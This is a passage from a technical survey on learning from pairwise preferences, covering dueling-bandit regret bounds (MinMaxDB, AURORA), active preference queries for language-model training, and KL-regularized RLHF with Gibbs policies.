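The payment is convex in p and linear in q, so the minimax theorem applies, and the learner can do equally well whether it moves first or second. If it moves second, it knows q and can choose p = q. The predicted margins then sum to zero, since each pair of actions appears twice with opposite signs. The remaining term is $(2/\gamma)\sum_i q_i/q_i$, which is at most 2K/γ. So some fixed p keeps the left side of every constraint at or below 2K/γ.

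This argument does not cover the case in which $q_i$ is zero and $1/p_i$ is infinite. Saha and Krishnamurthy handle it by mixing a small amount of uniform play into p, which gives 5K/γ when γ is at least 2K.

Adding the one-round bound over all rounds and applying the oracle's estimation guarantee gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{BR}}(T) \;\le\; \frac{5KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

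The two terms are equal at $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, where their sum is $\sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. The theorem requires $T \ge 4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ so that $\gamma$ is large enough.

For a class F of a million functions, Bayesian averaging keeps the expected total squared error of the win probabilities below ½ log|F|. A margin is twice the win probability minus 1, so the expected total squared error of the margins is four times as large, at most 2 log|F|, or about 28. With ten actions and a million rounds, the regret is at most about 37,000. On average, the best response to the learner's play would then win at most about 51.9% of the time.

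The bound grows with $\sqrt K$ even though the learner chooses among K² ordered pairs. If the learner treated every pair as a separate action in SquareCB, the factor would be K. MinMaxDB avoids this because the exploration term in each constraint depends only on $p_i$, the probability of one action. The learner draws the partner for each comparison from p, the same distribution that action i is compared with in the regret.

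The proof uses realizability only to bound the oracle's total squared distance to the true margins. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that the true preference function may therefore change over time, as long as the oracle can track it. Some online regression methods can do this when the total change is small.

### When preferences are differences in rewards

If the predicted margins have the form $Y_{ib} = r_i - r_b$, we can solve the constraints by hand. For any p, the average of the K left sides with weights $p_i$ is exactly 2K/γ, because the predicted margins cancel. The smallest limit that all of them can meet is therefore 2K/γ, with equality for every action. Writing $\bar r$ for the average predicted reward under p, this means

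$$r_i - \bar r + \frac{2}{\gamma p_i} = \frac{2K}{\gamma},$$

and solving for the probability gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\lambda + (\gamma/2)(r_{\max}-r_i)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest predicted reward and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is inverse gap weighting in the version from Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, apart from the scaling of γ. The learner needs no convex program, and one reward prediction per action is enough.

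Sekhari and colleagues prove directly that the original form of inverse gap weighting also works, by reducing the claim to SquareCB's one-round inequality. For a fixed partner b, they subtract b's predicted reward from all predictions and b's true reward from all true rewards. This leaves the gaps and the regret unchanged, but turns the prediction errors into errors in reward differences, which the oracle can learn from comparisons. Averaging over b gives the inequality for a random pair. With the constants of SquareCB's inequality, the regret in rewards is at most $\sqrt{2KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is now the oracle's total squared error on reward differences.

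Under Bradley-Terry, a flat link makes that error large, because the conversion from log loss multiplies it by 2/c. A learner can instead run MinMaxDB on predicted win margins. By Pinsker's inequality, the total squared error of these margins is at most twice the log-loss regret in expectation, whatever the slope of the link. The bound on best-response regret must then be converted into a bound on regret in rewards. If the best action's reward leads by u, its win margin is $2\sigma(u)-1$, which is concave for positive u. For leads of up to R, the margin is therefore at least $u\,(2\sigma(R)-1)/R$, so the regret in rewards is at most $R/(2\sigma(R)-1)$ times the best-response regret. Here are the two bounds for ten actions, a million rounds and a log-loss regret of 14.

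| Range of rewards | Inverse gap weighting on rewards | MinMaxDB on win margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 288,000 | 188,000 |
| 10 | 3,490,000 | 372,000 |

The bound for inverse gap weighting grows exponentially with the range, while the bound for MinMaxDB grows almost in proportion to it. MinMaxDB's bound grows more slowly because increasing a lead from 5 to 6 hardly changes the win margin. MinMaxDB also works with an oracle that averages the win probabilities of many reward functions. Inverse gap weighting can't use such an oracle directly, because these averages are generally not the win probabilities of any single reward function.

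### How close the bound is to optimal

Learning from comparisons is no easier than learning from rewards in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues reduce ordinary bandits to learning from comparisons and obtain a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for any algorithm. For finite classes, MinMaxDB's rate of $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ is optimal in T, and Saha and Krishnamurthy call it the optimal rate.

Without contexts, the same method's dependence on K is far from optimal. The learner has to estimate a single K × K matrix, and a class that approximates all such matrices has log|F| of order K², up to a logarithmic factor. This gives regret of order $\sqrt{K^3T}$, while the optimal rate is $\sqrt{KT}$. For ten actions and a million rounds, these expressions are about 32,000 and 3,200.

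Sparring reaches the optimal rate without estimating the matrix. Two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm each choose one of the two actions to compare, and the copy whose action wins receives a reward. Each copy must handle rewards that change arbitrarily, because the other copy keeps learning. Sparring with Exp4 extends this idea to contexts, but only for policy classes small enough to list.

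Optimistic methods are in between. Saha and Krishnamurthy adapt one from research on multi-step games. Their method adds a confidence bonus to every estimated margin and then computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over both actions from which neither player gains by switching to a fixed action. Without contexts, its regret is of order $K\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10,000 in the example. Like other confidence-bound methods, it requires a function class with valid confidence intervals that shrink as data arrive, such as linear functions.

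### A barrier without realizability

For ordinary contextual bandits, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues achieves $\sqrt T$ regret with a classification oracle, without assuming realizability. Its analysis relies on estimating every policy's regret to within a factor of 2, up to an error of order $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that no algorithm that learns from comparisons can maintain such estimates without incurring linear regret.

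The example has one context and three actions. A always beats B and ties with C, and B has a small margin ε over C. Playing A is optimal. The regret of C, measured against its strongest opponent, is ε, and the only way to estimate ε is to compare B with C. Each comparison of B with C incurs regret of 1/2 on average, because A always beats B.

After a million rounds, achieving an estimation error of $1/\sqrt T$ would require distinguishing ε = 0.001 from ε = 0.008. B's chance of winning differs by only 0.0035 between these values, and detecting that difference takes on the order of 20,000 comparisons. The regret from these comparisons is about 10,000, ten times $\sqrt T$, and it grows in proportion to T because the required accuracy increases with T.

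In an ordinary bandit, a learner can estimate the regret of C by playing two good actions, C and A. With general preferences, the regret of a good action can depend on how it does against a bad one. MinMaxDB doesn't need ε as an input, because its oracle only has to be accurate on the pairs the learner plays. The problem doesn't arise under the Bradley-Terry model either, because the results of A against B and of A against C determine the result of B against C.

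The result rules out one step of the known proofs, but Saha and Krishnamurthy leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists. The example also affects batch training. FALCON's analysis depends on the same kind of estimate for every policy, so it doesn't carry over directly to general preferences, even under realizability.

### Linear and neural methods

Methods designed for a particular class can have much better bounds than the reduction. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) studies Bradley-Terry preferences with rewards linear in d features. A comparison then depends only on the difference between two feature vectors, so the learner can estimate the reward weights by logistic regression on these differences.

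The simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, keeps every action that might still be the best, given the uncertainty in the estimates. It then plays the two of these whose reward difference is most uncertain. Since either could be the best, the comparison is informative without adding much regret. The total regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel goes through up to log T stages in each round. At each stage it either plays a pair it cannot yet estimate precisely enough, or drops the clearly worse actions and moves to the next stage. It fits a separate estimate for each stage, which improves the regret to order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches Saha and Gopalan's lower bound of $\sqrt{dT}$. In their experiments, however, the simpler algorithm often did better.

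With 20 features, ten actions and a million rounds, the two rates are about 20,000 and 6,800, ignoring constants and logarithms in T. The rate for MinMaxDB with the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster is $\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}$, or about 47,000. This is higher, but MinMaxDB allows adversarial contexts, while Saha and Gopalan require each round's set of actions to come independently from one distribution. Their algorithms also start with a phase of random comparisons, and their regret bounds contain the factor 1/c, where c is the smallest slope of the link. The range over which c is computed allows for errors in the estimated weights, so it can include score differences up to 4 even when the true ones are at most 2. At 4 the slope is about 0.018, which multiplies the bound by about 57.

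Verma and colleagues replace the linear rewards with a wide neural network that they retrain on all past comparisons by minimizing log loss. In each round, the first action is the one with the highest predicted reward. To choose the second, their UCB variant adds a bonus to each action's predicted reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus grows with the uncertainty about how the action's reward compares with the first action's, so it favours actions that differ from the first in ways earlier comparisons haven't tested.

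Their other variant uses Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on random guesses instead of optimistic ones. For each action, it draws a reward difference from a normal distribution centred on the predicted difference from the leader, with a wider spread when that prediction is less certain. The action with the highest draw becomes the leader's opponent. As with inverse gap weighting, an action with a low but uncertain prediction still gets an occasional comparison, but Thompson sampling requires an explicit estimate of that uncertainty.

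For the UCB variant, Verma and colleagues prove regret of order

$$\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{c} + \frac{B}{\sqrt c}\Bigr)\sqrt{\tilde d\,T},$$

up to logarithms and a regularization constant, where B bounds the complexity of the reward function and $\tilde d$ is an effective dimension that measures how many independent directions the compared pairs span. The Thompson-sampling variant also has a sublinear bound. The effective dimension must grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$ for the UCB bound to be useful, and it tends to be larger than for ordinary neural bandits because it covers every pair of actions instead of every single one. The proof also requires a very wide network and inputs that are sufficiently different from each other, the conditions that repeated prompts violate. Verma and colleagues tested both variants on synthetic problems, so their experiments don't show how well the methods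 work with real users' preferences.

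## Deciding when to ask for a comparison

MinMaxDB asks for a comparison in every round, so a run of a million rounds needs a million human judgments. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human feedback, with only about 30,000 judgments. If people have to be paid for their answers, a learner should ask only when the answer could change what it does, and we have to measure how many queries it makes as well as its regret.

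In selective sampling, the learner decides for each input whether to request an answer. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) does this with a regression oracle when the learner can request labels or rewards directly. AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, does it for comparisons. It picks two actions in every round, and both count toward the regret, but it can choose not to ask which is better.

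### How AURORA works

Like AdaCB, AURORA keeps track of which functions in F are still plausible. Let $f_s$ be the oracle's prediction function in round s. In each round t, the algorithm:

1. collects every f in F that stays close to the oracle's past predictions on the rounds with a query,

$$\sum_{s<t,\ \text{queried}} \bigl(f(x_s,a_s,b_s)-f_s(x_s,a_s,b_s)\bigr)^2 \le \beta,$$

2. lists as candidates all actions that at least one of these plausible functions ranks best in the current context,
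3. plays the candidate twice and asks nothing, if there is only one,
4. otherwise computes the width $w_t$, the largest disagreement between two plausible functions about any pair of candidates,
5. draws both actions uniformly from the candidates if the widths of all earlier queried rounds add up to less than $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, and otherwise draws them from a gap-weighted distribution with $\gamma=\sqrt{KT/\beta}$,
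6. asks for the comparison and updates the oracle.

The gap-weighted distribution in step 5 is MinMaxDB's, restricted to the candidates.

The tolerance β is of the same order as the oracle's regret, plus a term for the chance of failure. The oracle's estimation guarantee then implies that, with high probability, the true preference function $f^\star$ stays in the plausible set throughout the run, so the best action is always a candidate. When only one candidate remains, it must be the best action, so rounds without a query have no regret.

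In the other rounds, the width limits the regret. Let $a^\star$ be the best action and let a be any other candidate. Some plausible function f ranks a best, so $f(x_t,a^\star,a)$ is at most zero. If the best action leads every other action by at least Δ in every context, then

$$\Delta \;\le\; f^\star(x_t,a^\star,a) \;\le\; f^\star(x_t,a^\star,a)-f(x_t,a^\star,a) \;\le\; w_t .$$

Every candidate is worse than the best action by at most the width, and the width is at least Δ whenever AURORA requests a comparison. AURORA doesn't need Δ as an input.

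### Regret and query bounds

Let E be the eluder dimension of F at scale Δ, which limits how often F can surprise a learner at a new input. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\min\Bigl\{\sqrt{KT\beta},\ \frac{K^2\beta^2E}{\Delta}\Bigr\},\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim\min\Bigl\{T,\ \frac{K^3\beta^3E^2}{\Delta^2}\Bigr\}.$$

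The regret bound $\sqrt{KT\beta}$ holds for any gap. While AURORA explores uniformly, the widths limit its regret to about $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$ per action. Once it stops exploring uniformly, MinMaxDB's one-round inequality applies, and summing it over the remaining rounds gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\beta}$. The number of queries is at most $T$ because AURORA makes at most one query per round.

The bounds that depend on the gap come from counting the queried rounds in which plausible functions disagree by more than Δ about the compared pair. There are at most $(4\beta/\Delta^2+1)E$ such rounds. In every queried round, plausible functions disagree by at least Δ about some pair of candidates, and uniform exploration picks that pair with probability at least $1/K^2$. If the widths never reach the threshold, AURORA therefore makes about $K^2\beta E/\Delta^2$ queries, with regret of about $K^2\beta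 E/\Delta$.

If the widths do reach the threshold, this second quantity must be at least $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, up to logarithms. Squaring both sides shows that T is at most $K^3\beta^3E^2/\Delta^2$, so the query bound holds even if AURORA makes a query in every round. The higher powers of K, β and E in the theorem come from this case. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved.

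The lower bound on queries uses the same reduction from ordinary bandits as the lower bound on regret. A bandit learner simulates a comparison by playing two actions in consecutive rounds, declaring the one with the higher reward the winner, and flipping a coin if they tie. A comparison algorithm that needed too few queries would therefore break known limits for ordinary bandits. Any algorithm whose worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ must make on the order of $K/\Delta^2$ queries on some problem with gap $\Delta=\sqrt{K/T}$. For ten actions and a million rounds, this gap is about 0.003, and $K/\Delta^2$ is one million, the total number of rounds. AURORA's dependence on $T$ and $\Delta$ is thus optimal up to logarithmic factors, but its query bound has $K^3$ where the lower bound has $K$.

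### A large gap and a tiny one

Suppose the assistant has two answer styles, and one beats the other by the same margin m on every prompt. F contains every constant margin between −1 and 1, there are a million rounds, and β is 10. The threshold for the widths is then $\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000/10}\approx 447$. Once the oracle's predictions have settled near m, the plausible margins are those within about $\sqrt{10/n}$ of m, where n is the number of comparisons between different styles. During uniform exploration, AURORA draws the two styles independently, so half of its queries compare a style with itself and don't count towards n.

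If m is 0.5, the better style wins 75% of the time. The worse style stops being a candidate when $\sqrt{10/n}$ falls below 0.5, at n = 40, after about 80 queries. By then the widths add up to only about 110. AURORA plays the better style for the rest of the run and makes no more queries. Its expected regret is about 40, counting both actions.

If m is 0.001, ruling out the worse style takes about ten million comparisons. AURORA switches to the gap-weighted rule after about 740 rounds, but it still requests a comparison in every one of the million rounds. Even a learner that always showed the worse style would have a total regret of only 2,000. AURORA keeps requesting comparisons because it checks only whether the best action is certain, not how much regret a mistake would add. A learner that accepted a regret of up to 0.1 per action could stop once the width fell below 0.1, after about 4,000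 comparisons between the two styles.

### When some contexts are nearly tied

Real prompts rarely share a uniform gap, since some will have two answers that are almost equally good. Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the number of rounds in which the best action leads by at most ε. Without any change to the algorithm, Sekhari and colleagues replace the gap-dependent bounds with

$$\text{regret}\lesssim T_\varepsilon\beta+\frac{K^2\beta^2E}{\varepsilon},\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim\frac{T_\varepsilon^2\beta}{K}+\frac{K^3\beta^3E^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

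where E is now the eluder dimension at scale ε. The bounds hold for every ε, so the best value applies even though the learner doesn't know it.

The query bound depends on the square of $T_\varepsilon$, so it weakens quickly as near-ties become more common. With ten actions, a million rounds and β = 10, the first term reaches a million, the total number of rounds, when $T_\varepsilon$ is 1,000. If more than one prompt in a thousand is nearly tied, the theorem therefore no longer guarantees any saving. This is partly a weakness of the proof, because near-ties add only about $T_\varepsilon$ queries if the widths stay well below the threshold.

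### Learning from an expert over several steps

In imitation learning, an expert helps a learner act in a problem with H steps, such as a support conversation with H turns. Each action affects the situations that follow, and regret compares the learner's total reward with the expert's. AURORAE, also by Sekhari and colleagues, runs a separate copy of AURORA for each step. That copy proposes two actions and decides whether to ask the expert to compare them. The learner then takes one of the two at random.

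The expert judges an action by the total reward it would lead to if the expert took over afterwards. This reward is $Q_h(x,a)$ when the learner takes action $a$ in situation $x$ at step $h$, and $V_h(x)$ is the expected reward when the expert also chooses the action at step $h$. The preference function is $Q_h(x,a)-Q_h(x,b)$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

To compare the learner with the expert, imagine that the learner handles the first h steps and the expert handles the rest. Letting the learner handle one more step changes the expected total by the average of $Q_h(x_h,a_h)-V_h(x_h)$. Adding up these changes from the first step to the last gives the whole difference in reward:

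$$V_0^{\text{expert}}-V_0^{\text{learner}}=\sum_h\mathbb E\bigl[\max_aQ_h(x_h,a)-Q_h(x_h,a_h)\bigr]-\sum_h\mathbb E\bigl[\max_aQ_h(x_h,a)-V_h(x_h)\bigr].$$

The situations $x_h$ are those that the learner reaches. The first sum is the total regret of the H bandit problems, so AURORA's bound applies to each copy. This step relies on AURORA's guarantee for adversarial contexts, because the actions of one copy determine the contexts that later copies receive. The regret and the number of queries are at most H times AURORA's bounds.

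The second sum is never negative, and subtracting it allows the learner to beat the expert. Suppose a support agent opens half of all conversations with a clarifying question, for an average reward of 0.8, and answers the other half immediately, for an average of 0.4. The agent averages 0.6 overall. If the agent's comparisons reflect these rewards, the learner learns that asking first is better and earns close to 0.8. Over 10,000 conversations, the advantage term is 10,000 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2,000. With a bandit regret of 500, the learner finishes 1,500 ahead of the agent.

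This advantage exists only where the expert can recognize a better action than the one it would usually take, and it doesn't make the learner optimal. For example, if an opening is good only with a follow-up that the expert always gets wrong, the expert will rate that opening poorly and the learner will avoid it.

DAgger (2011) and AggreVaTe (2014), two standard methods for interactive imitation learning, ask for different information:

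| Method | What the learner needs | Guarantee allows the learner to beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The action the expert would take | No |
| AggreVaTe | The expert's actions and the rewards that follow | Yes |
| AURORAE | The expert's choice between two actions, on some steps | Yes |

AURORAE's worst-case regret bound is similar to AggreVaTe's, although a comparison contains much less information than an action with its rewards. But a comparison is not necessarily easier for the expert to give. To compare two replies mid-conversation, the expert has to foresee how the conversation would continue after each.

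### Why AURORA is hard to use directly

SquareCB only needs the oracle to make predictions and update itself. AURORA also has to determine whether any function in F both fits the past predictions and ranks a given action best. If rewards are linear in known features, this is a convex problem for each action. With a neural network, it is a nonconvex search over the weights, which the oracle doesn't do when it predicts or updates. AURORA must also store every comparison it queries and the oracle's prediction for each.

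An approximate search may miss the function that ranks the best action first. The learner might then be left with only one candidate action, the wrong one, and play it and stop asking for comparisons. Like the greedy method, it would collect no data in that context to correct the mistake. The same can happen if F doesn't contain the true preference function.

The bounds are also very large. With ten actions, an eluder dimension of 20, a gap of 1/4 and β = 10, the gap-dependent query bound is 6.4 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. With these values, the gap-dependent regret bound falls below $\sqrt{KT\beta}$ only after 6.4 billion rounds.

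Even β = 10 is optimistic, because the formula of Sekhari and colleagues gives a β above 900 for the linear link, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure. With that β, uniform exploration in the example with a margin of 0.5 would end after about 24 rounds. The gap-weighted rule would then seldom show the worse style, so ruling it out would take about 48,000 queries instead of 80, which is still less than 5% of the rounds. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work.

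Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the powers of K for rewards that are linear in d features. Their algorithm, APPO, measures how uncertain the reward difference between two answers is, given the directions that past comparisons cover, and requests a comparison only if this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Its regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$, and it makes on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries. For 20 features and a gap of $\Delta = 1/4$, that is about 6,400 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

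However, APPO has to know the gap to set its threshold, and it requires independent contexts. It also draws one of the two answers uniformly at random and counts only the regret of the other. This is justified by assuming that the user will pick the better answer, but users may still object to reading a random answer in every round.

### Tests on language-model data

Ji and colleagues also designed a practical method, ADPO, for language models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The model's implied reward for an answer depends on how much more likely it is to produce that answer than a fixed reference model is. ADPO collects a label when the implied rewards of two answers are within a threshold of each other. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction of which answer would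 be preferred.

Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

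ADPO scored higher than full DPO with 48% fewer labels, but stopping DPO early used 42% fewer and lowered its score by only 0.06 points. Without its own predictions as labels, ADPO scored slightly below both versions of DPO, so the selection rule alone did no better than stopping early. ADPO's lead also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scored 3.6 points above full DPO. On the other five, it scored 0.3 points lower on average. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of whether users would prefer the answers.

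In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. They assume that rewards are linear in known features. Many earlier methods request a comparison for the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, even if the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the predicted difference from the half-width of its confidence interval and selects the pair with the highest result. Suppose one pair has a predicted difference of 2 ± 1 and another has 0.1 ± 0.5. The first is more uncertain, but its winner is clear, so the rule selects the second.

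The saving can be large when only a few pairs have close rewards. For d unrelated pairs, one with a reward difference of ε and the rest with a difference of 1, Zhao and Jun show that asking about the most uncertain pair takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while their rule takes $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for general pools, but it must collect a second label for every query before its final fit, because its confidence bound does not apply to data that the learner chose based on earlier labels.

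They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when the greedy rule chose which comparisons to label than when random selection or any of four other rules chose the same number.

When the language model does learn, the benefit of active selection may disappear. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which each new batch of answers comes from the current model. They compared random selection with an active rule, using the same number of labels for each and AI judges instead of people. The active rule gave little or no consistent improvement in how often the judges preferred the trained model's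 answers to the original model's. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. They suggest that answers from the current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

The active rule did help in one case where training was unstable. Training Gemma-2B to be harmless with random selection lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With the active rule, the average changed by less than half a point. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

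These results don't rule out a benefit from asking about close comparisons, because the active rule of Oh and colleagues does nearly the opposite. It picks the prompts where the model's answers vary most, and then the pairs whose implied rewards differ most. ADPO would train on its own predictions for many of those pairs, and AURORA would query them only if the best answer were still uncertain.

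## Reward-model-guided policies kept close to a reference policy

A language model trained only to maximize a learned reward tends to find answers that score well but that people dislike, and its answers become less varied. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, a policy π that gives answer a with probability π(a) has the value

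$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r^\star(a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

The true reward $r^\star$ lies between 0 and 1. The KL term is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. A small regularization parameter η makes the penalty strong. Only the product of η and the range of rewards matters, so η = 10 on a scale from 0 to 1 has the same effect as η = 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

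### The best policy under the penalty

For any reward function r, the Gibbs policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{Z_r},\qquad Z_r=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}.$$

To see that this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(a)=\frac1\eta\bigl[\log\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\log Z_r\bigr]$. Substituting this expression for $r^\star$ in the objective, and writing $\pi^\star$ for the Gibbs policy of $r^\star$, leaves

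$$J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\log Z_{r^\star}-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^\star$. The regret of any other policy is therefore $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)/\eta$.

Here are the optimal policies for an assistant that chooses among three answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
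| Brief | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.087 | 0.000 |
| Detailed | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| Funny | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Expected reward | | 0.570 | 0.586 | 0.830 | 0.900 |

Adding the same number to every reward multiplies $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and $Z_r$ by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the reward difference:

$$\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_r(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,e^{\eta(r(a)-r(b))}.$$

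Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The reward-guided policy depends only on these differences, so the learner does not need to know the overall level of reward for a prompt.

### Why small errors cost so little

In an ordinary bandit, a small prediction error can change which action looks best, and the resulting loss is proportional to the error. The Gibbs policy instead changes smoothly with the predictions. Suppose two answers have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, and η is 1. If the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1, the policy chooses it with probability 0.525 and the regret is 0.0012. Doubling the error to 0.2 raises the regret to 0.0050, about four times as much.

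Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove the general version of this, building on earlier work. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $e=\hat r-r^\star$ its error. Move gradually from the truth to the estimate with $r_s=r^\star+s\,e$, where s goes from 0 to 1, and let $\pi_s$ be the Gibbs policy of $r_s$. Its regret is

$$G(s)=\frac1\eta\bigl(\log Z_{r^\star}-\log Z_{r_s}\bigr)+s\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[e].$$

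The derivative of $\frac1\eta\log Z_{r_s}$ is $\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[e]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[e]$ is η times the variance of e under $\pi_s$. The two terms of first order cancel, which leaves

$$G'(s)=\eta\,s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(e).$$

Since G(0) is zero, the mean value theorem says that the regret of the learned policy equals $G'(s)$ for some s between 0 and 1. Writing π′ for the Gibbs policy at that point,

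$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_{\hat r})\;\le\;\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi'}(e)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}[e^2].$$

The learner's data come from a slightly different policy than π′. But with rewards between 0 and 1, both $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and $Z_r$ lie between 1 and $e^\eta$. Every Gibbs policy therefore gives each answer a probability within a factor of $e^\eta$ of the reference probability, and any two Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. So an answer that is likely under π′ cannot be missing from the learner's data, whereas the greedy rule in an ordinary bandit could miss it.

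### A bound for any online regression oracle

Combining these two steps with an online regression oracle gives a simple learner. In each round it asks the oracle for predicted rewards, clips them to the range from 0 to 1, draws an answer from their Gibbs policy, and updates the oracle with the observed reward. If $D_t$ is the oracle's expected squared error on the answer played, the regret in round t is at most $\eta e^{2\eta}D_t$. Adding up the rounds gives

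$$\mathbb E[\text{regret}]\;\le\;\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

This bound is derived from the published steps and is not a theorem of Wang and colleagues, who refit by least squares and assume independent contexts. Their regret lemma averages over a distribution of contexts, but it holds for every distribution, including one that puts all its weight on the current context. The factor $e^{2\eta}$ also holds separately in each context. The oracle's guarantee covers arbitrary inputs, so the bound allows adversarial contexts.

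For a class of a million functions, exponential weights has an oracle regret of at most 27.6. With η = 1, the total regret is at most about 204, regardless of the number of rounds or answers per prompt. For linear rewards with 20 features, the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth bound of 217 on oracle regret gives a total regret bound of about 1,600 over a million rounds. For classes with sequential entropy $\varepsilon^{-1}$, the regret bound grows as $T^{1/3}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for SquareCB.

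Regularization doesn't make an unpredictable class learnable. In the threshold game with bisecting contexts, one action's reward is an unpredictable 0 or 1 and the other's is always 1/2. With equal reference probabilities and η = 1, the learner does best by playing both actions equally often, and its expected regret is still 0.031 in every round.

The argument also works with comparisons. A variance is the smallest mean squared distance to any constant, so changing from π′ to the played policy $\pi_t$ multiplies the variance of the reward error by at most $e^{2\eta}$. The variance under $\pi_t$ is half the expected squared error of the reward difference between two answers drawn independently from $\pi_t$. If an oracle predicts reward differences with a total squared error of 140, the earlier figure for a log-loss regret of 14, the regret is therefore at most about 520 at η = 1.

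### How optimism first gave logarithmic regret

Earlier analyses of the penalized objective discarded the KL terms partway through the proof. This left a sum of prediction errors to the first power, which led to a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps those terms and obtains a sum of squared errors instead.

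Their algorithm, KL-UCB, learns from rewards and assumes independent contexts. In each round it:

1. fits a reward function to all past data by least squares,
2. adds a bonus to each answer's predicted reward, which is larger if functions that agree on past data can disagree about this answer,
3. plays the Gibbs policy of these raised rewards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order

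$$\eta\,d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where N is the number of functions in the class and d is a version of the eluder dimension that also counts how large each surprise is.

The bound has no exponential factor because of the bonus. With high probability the raised rewards are never below the true ones, so e is never negative. Moving from the true rewards to the raised ones then shifts probability towards answers with larger errors. The expected squared error therefore rises along the whole path, and it is largest under the policy the learner actually plays. (Its derivative is η times the covariance of e and $e^2$, which cannot be negative when e isn't.)

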